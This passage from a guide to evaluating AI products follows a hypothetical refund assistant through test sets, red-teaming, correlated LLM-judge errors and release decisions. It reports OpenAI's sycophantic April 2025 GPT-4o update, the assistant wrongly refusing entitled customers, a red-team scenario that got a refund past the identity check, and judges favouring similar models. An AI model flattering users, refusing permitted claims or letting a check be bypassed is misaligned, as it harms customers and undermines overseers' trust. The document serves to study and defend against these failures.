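A third trial shows most clearly how engagement and course evaluations can miss a benefit. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial with 7,200 students in which instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the method of analysis. Engagement and course evaluations did not detectably change, and the estimates for both were slightly negative. The margins of error were too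 wide to rule out a modest change in either direction, but a university that relied on those two measures would have had no sign that the tools worked.

When the researchers asked students in the same trial directly about the AI tools, 16 times as many said the tools had improved the course as said they had made it worse. Only 41% of the students answered that survey. Reported satisfaction therefore depended heavily on whether the researchers asked about the course or the tools.

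The choice of comparison also matters. In *One Click Away*, a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, students who used Khan Academy's practice software with an AI tutor gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year in mathematics. That is similar to the gain from Khan Academy without the tutor, so the trial provides little evidence that the AI tutor added to the gain. Likewise, if the refund shop compares its assistant with having no chat service, it may credit the language model with benefits that a simple online form would also have provided.

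The shop's live measure counts a conversation as a success if there is no handover and no further contact. It would therefore also count a customer who was entitled to a refund but gave up after being refused. To measure the intended outcome, refund staff would have to take a random sample of customers from each version, use the order records to work out who was entitled to a refund, and check who was paid.

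## How much each added method catches

The refund shop now runs a test set, red-team exercises, an LLM judge and several live checks, and each costs money. The usual argument for running them all is the "Swiss cheese" model from safety engineering. Each method is a slice with holes, and a failure reaches customers only where the holes in every slice line up. Anthropic makes this argument to product teams but gives no figures for how often one method catches what another missed. How often that happens depends on whether the methods miss the same failures.

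### When multiplying miss rates goes wrong

Suppose the assistant has 100 distinct defects, such as refusing customers who mention an emergency even when they are entitled to what they ask for. The test set catches 60% of them, red-teaming catches 50%, and an LLM judge reading simulated conversations catches 40%. If the methods missed defects independently of one another, about 12 defects would escape all three, because 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12.

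This works only if the misses are independent, so that a defect the red-teamers missed is no more likely than any other to get past the test set. But some defects are harder to find than others, whatever the method. Suppose half are easy and half are hard:

| Defects | Test set catches | Red-teaming catches | LLM judge catches | Number that escape all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 0.3 |
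| 50 hard | 30% | 20% | 10% | 25.2 |
| All 100 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 25.5 |

The average catch rates are the same as before, but more than twice as many defects go undetected. A defect that the test set misses is probably hard to catch, so the other methods will probably miss it too.

Two methods that specialise in different defects can together catch more than independence predicts. Suppose instead that half the defects are wrong decisions on ordinary claims, and the other half are weaknesses that only a manipulative customer would expose. The test set catches 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second, while red-teaming catches 10% and 90%. Their averages are still 60% and 50%, so independence predicts that 20% of defects will escape both. If the methods' misses are independent within each kind, only 8% escape both, the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.7 × 0.1.

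### The covariance formula

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the general rule for conventional software. Let a be the chance that method A misses a particular defect, and b the chance that method B misses it. Both vary from defect to defect. With E standing for the average over all defects, the rule is:

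P(both miss) = E(a)·E(b) + Cov(a, b)

The first term is the prediction under independence. The second is the covariance, the average of (a − E(a))·(b − E(b)). It is positive when defects that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for it. For the test set and red-teaming, the covariance is +0.09 in the easy-and-hard example, so together they miss 29% of defects. In the specialist example it is −0.12, which gives the 8% miss rate.

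If the shop repeats one method, for example by running a second test set of the same kind, a and b are equal and the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative. Repeating a method therefore never catches more defects than the independence prediction, and it catches fewer whenever some defects are harder to catch than others. In both examples, two test sets would miss 25% of the defects, compared with an independence prediction of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

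For the shop, adding red-teaming is far better than repeating the test set in the specialist example, where it cuts misses to 8%, but worse in the easy-and-hard example, where it leaves 29%. A weaker method with the same blind spots can add less than another round of the old one. But Littlewood and colleagues prove that when two methods are equally good if repeated, one round of each misses no more than two rounds of either. This is because the average of (a − b)² cannot be negative, so the pair's miss rate can never exceed the average of the two repeated methods' miss rates.

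An experiment on two simulated railway-signalling programs, each with eight planted faults, illustrates the theory. Twenty-seven students looked for the faults by reading the code and 36 by running tests. In the second program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code checkers missed one fault. Another fault was missed by 28% of the testers and 81% of the code checkers.

| Faults left undetected | Program 1 | Program 2 |
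|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of code checking | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two rounds of testing | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One round of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One round of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

Using both methods was the best choice for each program, even though their misses overlapped slightly in the first. No student used both methods, so Littlewood and colleagues calculated the combined figures from the separate miss rates. They assumed that whether one method finds a particular fault does not change the other's chance of finding it. That assumption is reasonable for strangers working separately, but less so for a product team in which the same people plan every test, because anything they forget will be missing from every test.

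### Why tests of AI products share blind spots

The refund assistant, the test set's recorded answers and the judge's rubric all rely on the same written policy. If staff normally accept late returns of faulty goods but the policy omits this exception, the assistant will refuse these returns, and both the test set and the judge will mark the refusals as correct. Refund staff know the exception from experience, so they might catch the mistake when red-teaming, but only if their briefing covers wrongful refusals as well as fraud.

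A similar problem arises when one family of models both writes the test cases and grades the results. If the model writes no case about a customer who received the item as a gift, it may also miss the assistant's mistakes when grading a real conversation with such a customer. Real requests and human graders reduce this risk because neither depends on the model.

The judge may also make the same errors as the product. Suppose the assistant counts the return period from the order date instead of the delivery date and wrongly refuses a return. A judge that misreads the policy the same way will approve the refusal.

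*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

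Random picks are a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would cluster on them too. Errors in the answer key could also raise the figures, since two models that gave the right answer would then count as sharing a mistake. Even if both explanations hold, the shared errors can still harm a company that uses one model to check another.

Better models may make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after accounting for shared developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models. It compared only models from different developers, using a similarity measure that removes the agreement expected from the two models' accuracy alone.

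Shared errors distort a judge's scores in a predictable direction. When Kim and colleagues used each model's answers to grade the others, each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Companies often use a cheap model in the product and a better one as the judge, so shared errors make the product look better than it is.

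Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers from other models without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects real quality, since accurate models resemble one another, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. The study cannot prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

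### Adding more judges

A panel of judges from different companies looks like an obvious remedy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

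effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though a team needs human labels to identify the best judge.

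Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. The average correlation was only about 0.05 lower between judges from different families than between judges from the same family, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. People disagreed on many of the items, so some of the judges' "errors" were reasonable minority views. But Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes, 2.0, on a set of answer pairs with clearer labels.

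Judges that work differently can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. They checked how three ordinary LLM judges had ruled on 84 of the most confident errors by one of these models, Jev. The LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

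People had also disagreed about many of these cases, and all the judges used criteria that may have left out conventions the human raters followed. A gap in the rubric can therefore look like a flaw the models share. Knowing this helps the refund shop, which can rewrite its rubric much more easily than it can find an independent model.

The researchers also tried keeping a decision model's confident verdicts and sending uncertain cases to an LLM judge. With the cheaper LLM judges, this improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the most favourable cut-off. On most of the nine sets of cases, the combination matched the best LLM judge at less than half the cost. For the shop, adding a second judge is therefore more useful for saving money than for finding more errors.

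To find more errors, the shop needs methods that use different evidence. Code that reads the payment records will detect a missing refund, however convincing the assistant's message is. A customer can report that an explanation was confusing even if every model interpreted it correctly.

### Estimating how many defects nobody found

A team can measure the overlap on its own product by recording every method that finds each defect, not just the first. Suppose the test set finds 30 defects in the refund assistant, red-teaming finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists. Together, the two methods have found 40 different defects.

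Capture–recapture, a technique biologists use to count wild animals, gives an estimate of how many remain. Red-teaming found ten of the 30 defects on the test set's list, or one in three. If it also finds one in three of all defects, its total of 20 implies that there are 60. In general:

total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 30 × 20 / 10 = 60

That leaves 20 defects that neither method found. This estimate is rough because the counts are small. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total to 58, with a 95% interval from about 40 to 77, so the number of unseen defects could be anywhere from zero to nearly 40.

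The estimate also requires careful records and testing the same version of the assistant with both methods. If developers repair a defect as soon as the test set finds it, the red-teamers cannot find it too, so the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. Logging one defect under two names also makes the estimate too high, while merging two different defects makes it too low.

Even with perfect records, shared blind spots make the estimate too low. In the easy-and-hard example, the test set finds 60 of the 100 defects, red-teaming finds 50, and 39 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 77. The shop has already found 71, so it would expect six more, but 29 remain. The two lists overlap heavily because both methods find the easy defects, and the more the lists overlap, the lower the formula's estimate of what remains. Defects that neither method can find, such as those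 in a language nobody tests, have no effect on the estimate.

Specialised methods cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. In that example the shop finds 92 defects, 18 of them on both lists, and the formula estimates a total of 167 when the true total is 100. The shop can correct this by estimating ordinary claims and manipulation separately, which correctly gives 50 defects for each. It cannot do the same for easy and hard defects, because nobody knows how many hard ones are missing.

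Failures shared between sources can make estimates badly wrong, as an experiment on a related problem shows. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used incomplete logs to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true number in only ten of 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. When Theodoro added a record of the system's end state, the interval contained the true number in 269 runs. The study excluded 23 of the 300 planned runs because of data problems, but the second result would still be far better even if the interval had missed the true number in all 23.

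The estimates alone did not show when they were wrong. Theodoro therefore recommends checking how each log collects its data before trusting the result. The refund shop would need to ask who wrote each test, which documents they used and which customers they left out. If the methods have much in common, the shop should treat 60 as a minimum.

Planted defects give a more direct check. The shop could put 20 known faults into a copy of the assistant and run both methods on it. If the test set misses eight, red-teaming misses ten, and the misses are independent, about four faults should escape both methods. If seven escape both, the methods' blind spots overlap heavily. Unlike the defect log, this test includes the faults that neither method found, although the shop can plant only the kinds of fault it has already thought of.

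### When another method is worth its cost

The value of an added method depends on what the team already runs. In the shop's log, red-teaming found 20 defects, but the test set had already caught 10 of them. If the exercise cost $4,000, that is $200 per defect found but $400 per new defect. If red-teaming had come first, the test set would have found 20 defects that red-teaming missed. It makes sense to run the cheap, repeatable method first and judge the expensive one by the new defects it finds.

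Companies need such counts from their own products, because figures from elsewhere may not apply, and the Singapore pilot collected none. A study of ordinary software gives some idea of how much two methods can differ. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk had language models look for weaknesses in JavaScript code and compared the results with those of its own scanning tool. Of the flaws on the tool's list, one configuration of Claude Opus 4.6 found all the SQL injection flaws, which let attackers send commands to a database, but only 8% of the missing resource limits and none of the insecure connections.

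The models also reported 161 problems that were not on the list. Eighty of these appeared in only one of five identical runs, and 22 appeared in all five. Repeating an AI review can therefore produce new findings, but some will be false alarms that people have to spend time checking. Because Snyk's own tool defined the list, the study cannot show which method is better overall.

A simple count of new defects also leaves out how much each one matters. Littlewood and colleagues show that a method can find many faults and barely improve reliability if users rarely trigger them. In the earlier example, the product wrongly refused customers who mentioned an emergency in 120 of 10,000 conversations, and gave refunds to fraudsters in about two. Fixing the first defect helps far more customers, but the second breaks the hard limit and would cost the shop far more if the trick spread. Finding one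 defect like the second could justify the expense of the whole red-team exercise, while finding ten curt replies probably would not.

If a method finds nothing new for several rounds, the shop could run it less often, as long as a test with planted defects shows that the method can still find them. More testing also does little good while the developers still have many serious defects to fix.

Extra judges are cheap by comparison. Using nine instead of one would raise the cost of grading 300 conversations from $6 to $54. The larger risk is that the shop will stop reading conversations because the judges all pass them. The extra $48 would pay for staff to grade nine of the conversations that the first judge passed, and they might recognise a customer who should have had a refund under the unwritten exception.

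## Reaching a release decision when the methods disagree

The refund shop would like to release the current version of its assistant. The assistant made the right decision in 96% of test cases and withstood 18 of the 20 red-team scenarios. About 90% of the judged conversations were acceptable, although the true rate could be from 86% to 93%. But in one of the two red-team scenarios the assistant failed, the tester got a refund without passing the identity check.

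The results differ partly because they measure different things. The test-set figure covers only the decision, whereas a judged conversation also fails if the explanation is wrong, unclear or rude, so 96% and 90% can both be accurate. The red-team figure covers only deliberate attacks. The shop still has to make one release decision from these results, and the outcome depends on the rule it uses.

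### Three decision rules

The simplest rule is a weighted average. With equal weights, the assistant scores (96 + 90 + 90)/3 = 92%, which is above 90%, so the shop would release it. Different weights would hardly matter, because no weighting can bring the average below the lowest result, 89.7%. The refund to a stranger counts as one failed scenario out of 20, so it lowers the average by less than two points.

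A team can increase an average by working on whichever score is easiest to improve, even if the product stays the same. If the testers added 20 easy scenarios and the assistant withstood them all, its red-team score would rise to 95% and its average to nearly 94%. Skipping a test can also raise the average. If the shop had never graded the conversations, the other two results would average 93%.

A stricter rule requires the assistant to pass every criterion. If the shop demands 90% on each of the three results and no refunds to unverified customers, the assistant fails. That is the right decision, but the rule would still reject the assistant after the shop fixed the identity failure, because 89.7% is 0.3 points short, even though that gap is less than a tenth of the margin of error.

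Every extra criterion adds another chance of rejecting a good product by mistake. Suppose a product is good enough on ten criteria, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it. If the errors are independent, the product has about a 40% chance of failing at least one test. A team can avoid this by setting very low thresholds, but then the rule no longer protects users from bad products.

With hard limits plus judgment, the refund to a stranger blocks the release regardless of the other results. People weigh everything else, considering the margins of error and how much each failure matters. This approach suits the shop best because it has one criterion that allows no exceptions and another that it can only estimate.

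A hard limit is easiest to meet when nobody looks closely for failures. If the shop had run only five of its 20 red-team scenarios, chosen at random, it would have had a one-in-four chance of including the one that exposed the identity failure. It should therefore also set a minimum amount of red-teaming in advance. People can use judgment to excuse unwelcome results, so those who make the decision should write down their reasons.

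| Rule | Decision | What it rewards | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Release | Gains on whatever is easiest to raise | A serious failure that affects few test cases |
| Every criterion must pass | Block | Balanced results, or low thresholds | How far the product missed, and how much that matters |
| Hard limits plus judgment | Block | Avoiding the named failures, or not looking for them | The reasons for the decision, unless someone records them |

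### Two release gates

Some companies build such rules into software, which then approves or stops each version. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes 38 test runs of an internal marketing assistant that had to meet all five thresholds, including passing 95% of its safety tests and citing sources in 80% of the answers that needed them. The software rejected a version if any score was below 70% of its threshold. If a version missed a threshold by less than that, engineers decided whether to release it.

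The gate approved 36 runs and rejected two. In both rejected runs, the assistant completed 100% of its tasks but cited sources in only 50% of the answers that needed them. An average would have missed this because the four percentage results averaged 86.75%, just above the 86.25% average of their thresholds, and the fifth result, response time, was also acceptable. Maiorano calls the two versions severe failures, but the missing citations are the only evidence of that, because the assistant had no outside users whose experience could confirm it.

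The gate also allowed some safety failures. The assistant scored below 100% on safety in 34 of the 36 approved runs. A hard limit like the refund shop's identity rule would have blocked those 34 runs.

Maiorano also compared the gate's verdicts with those of an LLM judge and found agreement barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.13. The judge could not detect slow responses or requests sent to the wrong part of the system, because neither appears in the text of an answer, but it flagged poor content that the gate's checks had missed. Low agreement between two methods can therefore mean they measure different things, in which case a team should act on both results instead of averaging them.

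*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that is closer to hard limits plus judgment. An Italian IT consultancy uses it to test clients' assistants that answer questions from company documents. The consultants set each check to observe, review or block. Certain failures, such as leaking personal data, block a version even if the check is set to observe. Missing results can never lead to approval. An LLM judge's score can block a version only after the consultants have validated the judge against human labels from the client's field.

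The gate also compares each new version with the old one. The default rule for this comparison is lenient, stopping the new version only if there is at least a 50% chance that its pass rate has fallen by more than three points. In simulations where the new version was worse, the gate's "decision-grade" settings still approved it 22% to 35% of the time, compared with 29% to 42% for a simpler gate. Consultants review the cases that the gate does not approve, so they could miss these mistaken approvals.

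### NIST's pilot of three kinds of test

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes ARIA 0.1, a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that combined averages with a worst-score rule. Five organisations submitted seven applications, which discussed television series without spoilers, planned meals around people's diets, or gave travel advice.

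Each application in NIST's ARIA pilot went through three kinds of test. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) sets out what NIST wanted to learn from each. Fixed prompts would confirm that an application did what its developer claimed. Red-teaming would identify the conditions in which its safeguards failed. In field testing, people would use the application normally, so NIST could learn how often they came across helpful or harmful information and what they thought of it.

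NIST (2025) lists only three fixed test prompts for television, five for travel and eight for meals, including a request for a July 4th hamburger recipe suitable for someone with coeliac disease. Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the pilot, and the red-teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. In 111 of one set of 741 judgments, the annotators could not tell whether the application had broken its rules.

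Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) explain in *Branching Out* how NIST scored three of the applications. They state that people, not an LLM judge, produced all the results they present. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher is worse. For red-teaming and field testing, the score is the average of the annotators' score and the users' score. In red-teaming, for example, the travel planner got 3.52 from annotators and 2.24 from users, which gives 2.88. The fixed prompts had only annotators' scores. An application's overall score is the worst of its scores from the three tests.

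| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall (worst score) | If NIST had averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| B: television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
| C: meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

Each application got its worst score from a different kind of test, so if NIST had dropped any one of the three kinds of test, one application would have looked better. Without the fixed prompts, for example, the meal planner's overall score would have been 3.39 instead of 6.30.

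NIST warns that comparisons between the applications are "not meaningful", because each is a different system doing a different task. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores do not yet account for measurement uncertainty, and that the meal planner's high score is based on small samples. A worst-score rule makes small samples more of a problem, because it tends to select the test with the unluckiest result. If all three tests had the same true score and each measurement had a standard error of one point, the worst score would be about 0.85 points too high on average.

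The rule also applies only at the final step, so averaging at earlier steps can still hide a problem. In field testing, annotators gave the travel planner 7.41 for including low-value information, but averaging this with other ratings brought its field-testing score down to 2.36. Its overall score came from red-teaming.

When tests disagree, the reason may matter more than the final score. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations for why the meal planner did poorly on fixed prompts but well in field testing. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may handle single scripted requests poorly, or the prompts may not resemble what people actually ask. The first two would justify fixing the product, and the third would justify rewriting the test.

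Even a precise score would not settle whether to release an application. According to its *ARIA Program Companion Document*, NIST does not set thresholds for its measurements, so each organisation has to decide what is good enough. A worst-score rule would not solve the refund shop's problem either, because it would give the assistant 89.7%, which looks almost good enough and would not show the refund to a stranger.

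### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after good test results and despite misgivings among its expert testers. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good. But the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

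The A/B tests also looked good. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that these users were also more likely to return each day. But some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, the experts had identified the problem and were not just reporting a vague feeling.

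OpenAI had to decide whether the experts' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because users who had tried it responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The users' approval was probably weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and used the same kind of rating as one measure in its A/B tests, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both. The experts instead compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written rules.

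The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users complained at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

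Restoring the old version solved only part of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic, but OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep improvements in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, although they do not attribute these to the April update alone. A version that wins an A/B test or a pairwise comparison may still not be good enough to release.

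None of the three decision rules would have stopped this release automatically. The measured results were good on average, and the update met the formal criteria. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so no hard limit applied to flattery. Only human judgment could have stopped the update, and the people making the decision trusted the measured results more than the experts.

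OpenAI responded by making hallucination (inventing facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence if necessary, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It said it would explain the known limitations of even small updates.

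OpenAI also said it would change what it counted as success. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about how long they spent using ChatGPT, though it still tracked how often they returned.

It is harder to tell how much these promises affected later decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted in July that OpenAI had not arranged independent verification of its fixes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts considered GPT-5, released in August, safer than GPT-4o. But in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

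### Giving expert unease more weight

Acting on experts' unease could also block good releases. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argues that models with odd behaviour are common and that their problems can be very hard to identify. For example, many programmers considered Claude 3.7 worse than its predecessor because of its strange behaviour, but the problems were minor. In this view, OpenAI's decision was difficult and looks obvious only in hindsight.

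The more often experts' unease is a false alarm, the more good updates a company loses by acting on it. OpenAI's account omits the number of earlier updates that worried its experts but turned out well. Suppose five in every 100 updates have a serious flaw that the other tests miss. If experts feel uneasy about four of those five and 19 of the 95 sound updates, only four of their 23 warnings (17%) point to a serious flaw. Blocking every update that worried them would stop 19 sound updates along with the four flawed ones.

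A short delay does much less harm than a permanent block, and it gives experts time to design a test for what worries them. OpenAI's testers could have given the old and new versions the same 100 bad business plans and counted how often each version praised them. They would also have needed to check the answers against OpenAI's written rules, because the old version was sycophantic too. If the results had been acceptable, the update could have gone ahead a few days late.

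When a worry is too vague to test in a few days, the release decision should depend on how much harm the product could do and whether the company could undo it. If the refund shop's staff dislike the assistant's tone but can't explain why, the shop can try the assistant on a small share of customers. A company whose chatbot advises people in distress should delay the release until it understands the problem.

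### From a result to a repair

A team that blocks a release still needs to know what to change. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 and found that 17 had trouble turning test results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap.

An evaluation result can be hard to act on because it is ambiguous or because it has many possible causes. In one ambiguous case, a tester, a young Black woman, told a team that its chatbot seemed patronising. The team accepted this but could not tell whether to change the instructions, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the whole flow of the conversation. In other cases the result is specific but its cause is unclear. A low score might come from the model, its settings, the wording of its instructions or the way the product finds documents. One practitioner described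 a failure caused by six components in combination.

Van der Maden and colleagues propose three remedies, based on what worked for the more successful teams and on related research:

- Plan the tests while designing the product. For each component, the team writes down its most likely failure, how to detect that failure and what to adjust if it happens.
- Keep a shared record of what people notice, and discuss it regularly. Experts should explain why an output is bad as well as marking it wrong.
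- Change one thing at a time, measure the effect, and record whether the team kept the change.

The evidence for these remedies is limited. One team said keeping such records had saved it weeks, but the study relied on participants' accounts of their own work and did not test whether the remedies improved products. Many participants also came from professional networks, so the sample may overrepresent people who already care about evaluation.

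Testing changes one at a time can also miss problems that arise only when the changes are combined. In the ChatGPT update, each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. A team should therefore test the combined version too. If it is worse than expected, the team can remove each change in turn. With four changes, that takes four extra tests, whereas testing every combination would take 16.

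The refund shop has two problems to solve. The developers easily trace the identity failure to the payment software and change it to require a successful identity check before every refund. The red-teamers then repeat all 20 scenarios and try new attacks on the identity check.

Meeting the 90% criterion takes more work. Staff graded 200 random conversations and failed 22, a pass rate of 89%. Suppose that ten of those failed because the assistant promised a payment date that is not in the policy. The developers change only the instruction about dates and run those ten conversations again. If all ten pass and the repair works as well for other customers, the true pass rate should rise by about five points, to about 94%.

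Staff then grade 300 new conversations, at a cost of $1,500, and pass 285. The 95% interval runs from about 92.5% to 97.5%, so the shop can be confident that the assistant meets its criterion. Without the repair, if the true rate was 89.7%, grading more conversations would only have shown more precisely that the assistant fell short.

### Who may stop a release

Test results can't protect anyone unless someone has the authority to act on them. In the interviews by van der Maden and colleagues, the practitioner whose colleagues had no plan for a score of 0.5 also asked whether bad scores would lead the company to withdraw its product, and nobody answered. Another practitioner said that when testers report a problem late in development without a solution, colleagues release the product anyway and promise to deal with the problem later. The public could not tell who had authorised OpenAI's April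 update or what standard it had to meet, and Georgetown Law listed both as open questions three months later.

The refund shop should assign this authority before it has any results. Software can enforce the hard limit by blocking the release of any version that paid an unverified customer in testing. The product manager decides whether the other results are good enough. But product managers are often under pressure to launch on time, so the shop should not let the product manager waive the hard limit or change its definition without the fraud team's agreement.

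The head of the refund team and the security specialists should each be able to delay a release for three working days by putting a concern in writing. They use that time to test the concern. If the product manager still releases the product, the manager records why. After a year or two, the shop can count how many concerns were justified and decide whether three days is too long or too short.

Stopping a live product has to be quicker. The developer on call should not need anyone's permission to switch off the assistant's ability to issue refunds, and staff can handle claims until the developers find the fault. A false alarm would take up some staff time. Handing claims to staff is also safer than restoring the previous version of the assistant, which may have the same fault.

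Suppose the repaired assistant still makes the right decision in 96% of the test cases, and neither the repeated scenarios nor the new attacks produce a refund to an unverified customer. No one raises a concern, and the product manager approves the release. The shop starts with a small share of its customers, and staff approve the first 100 refunds as planned.
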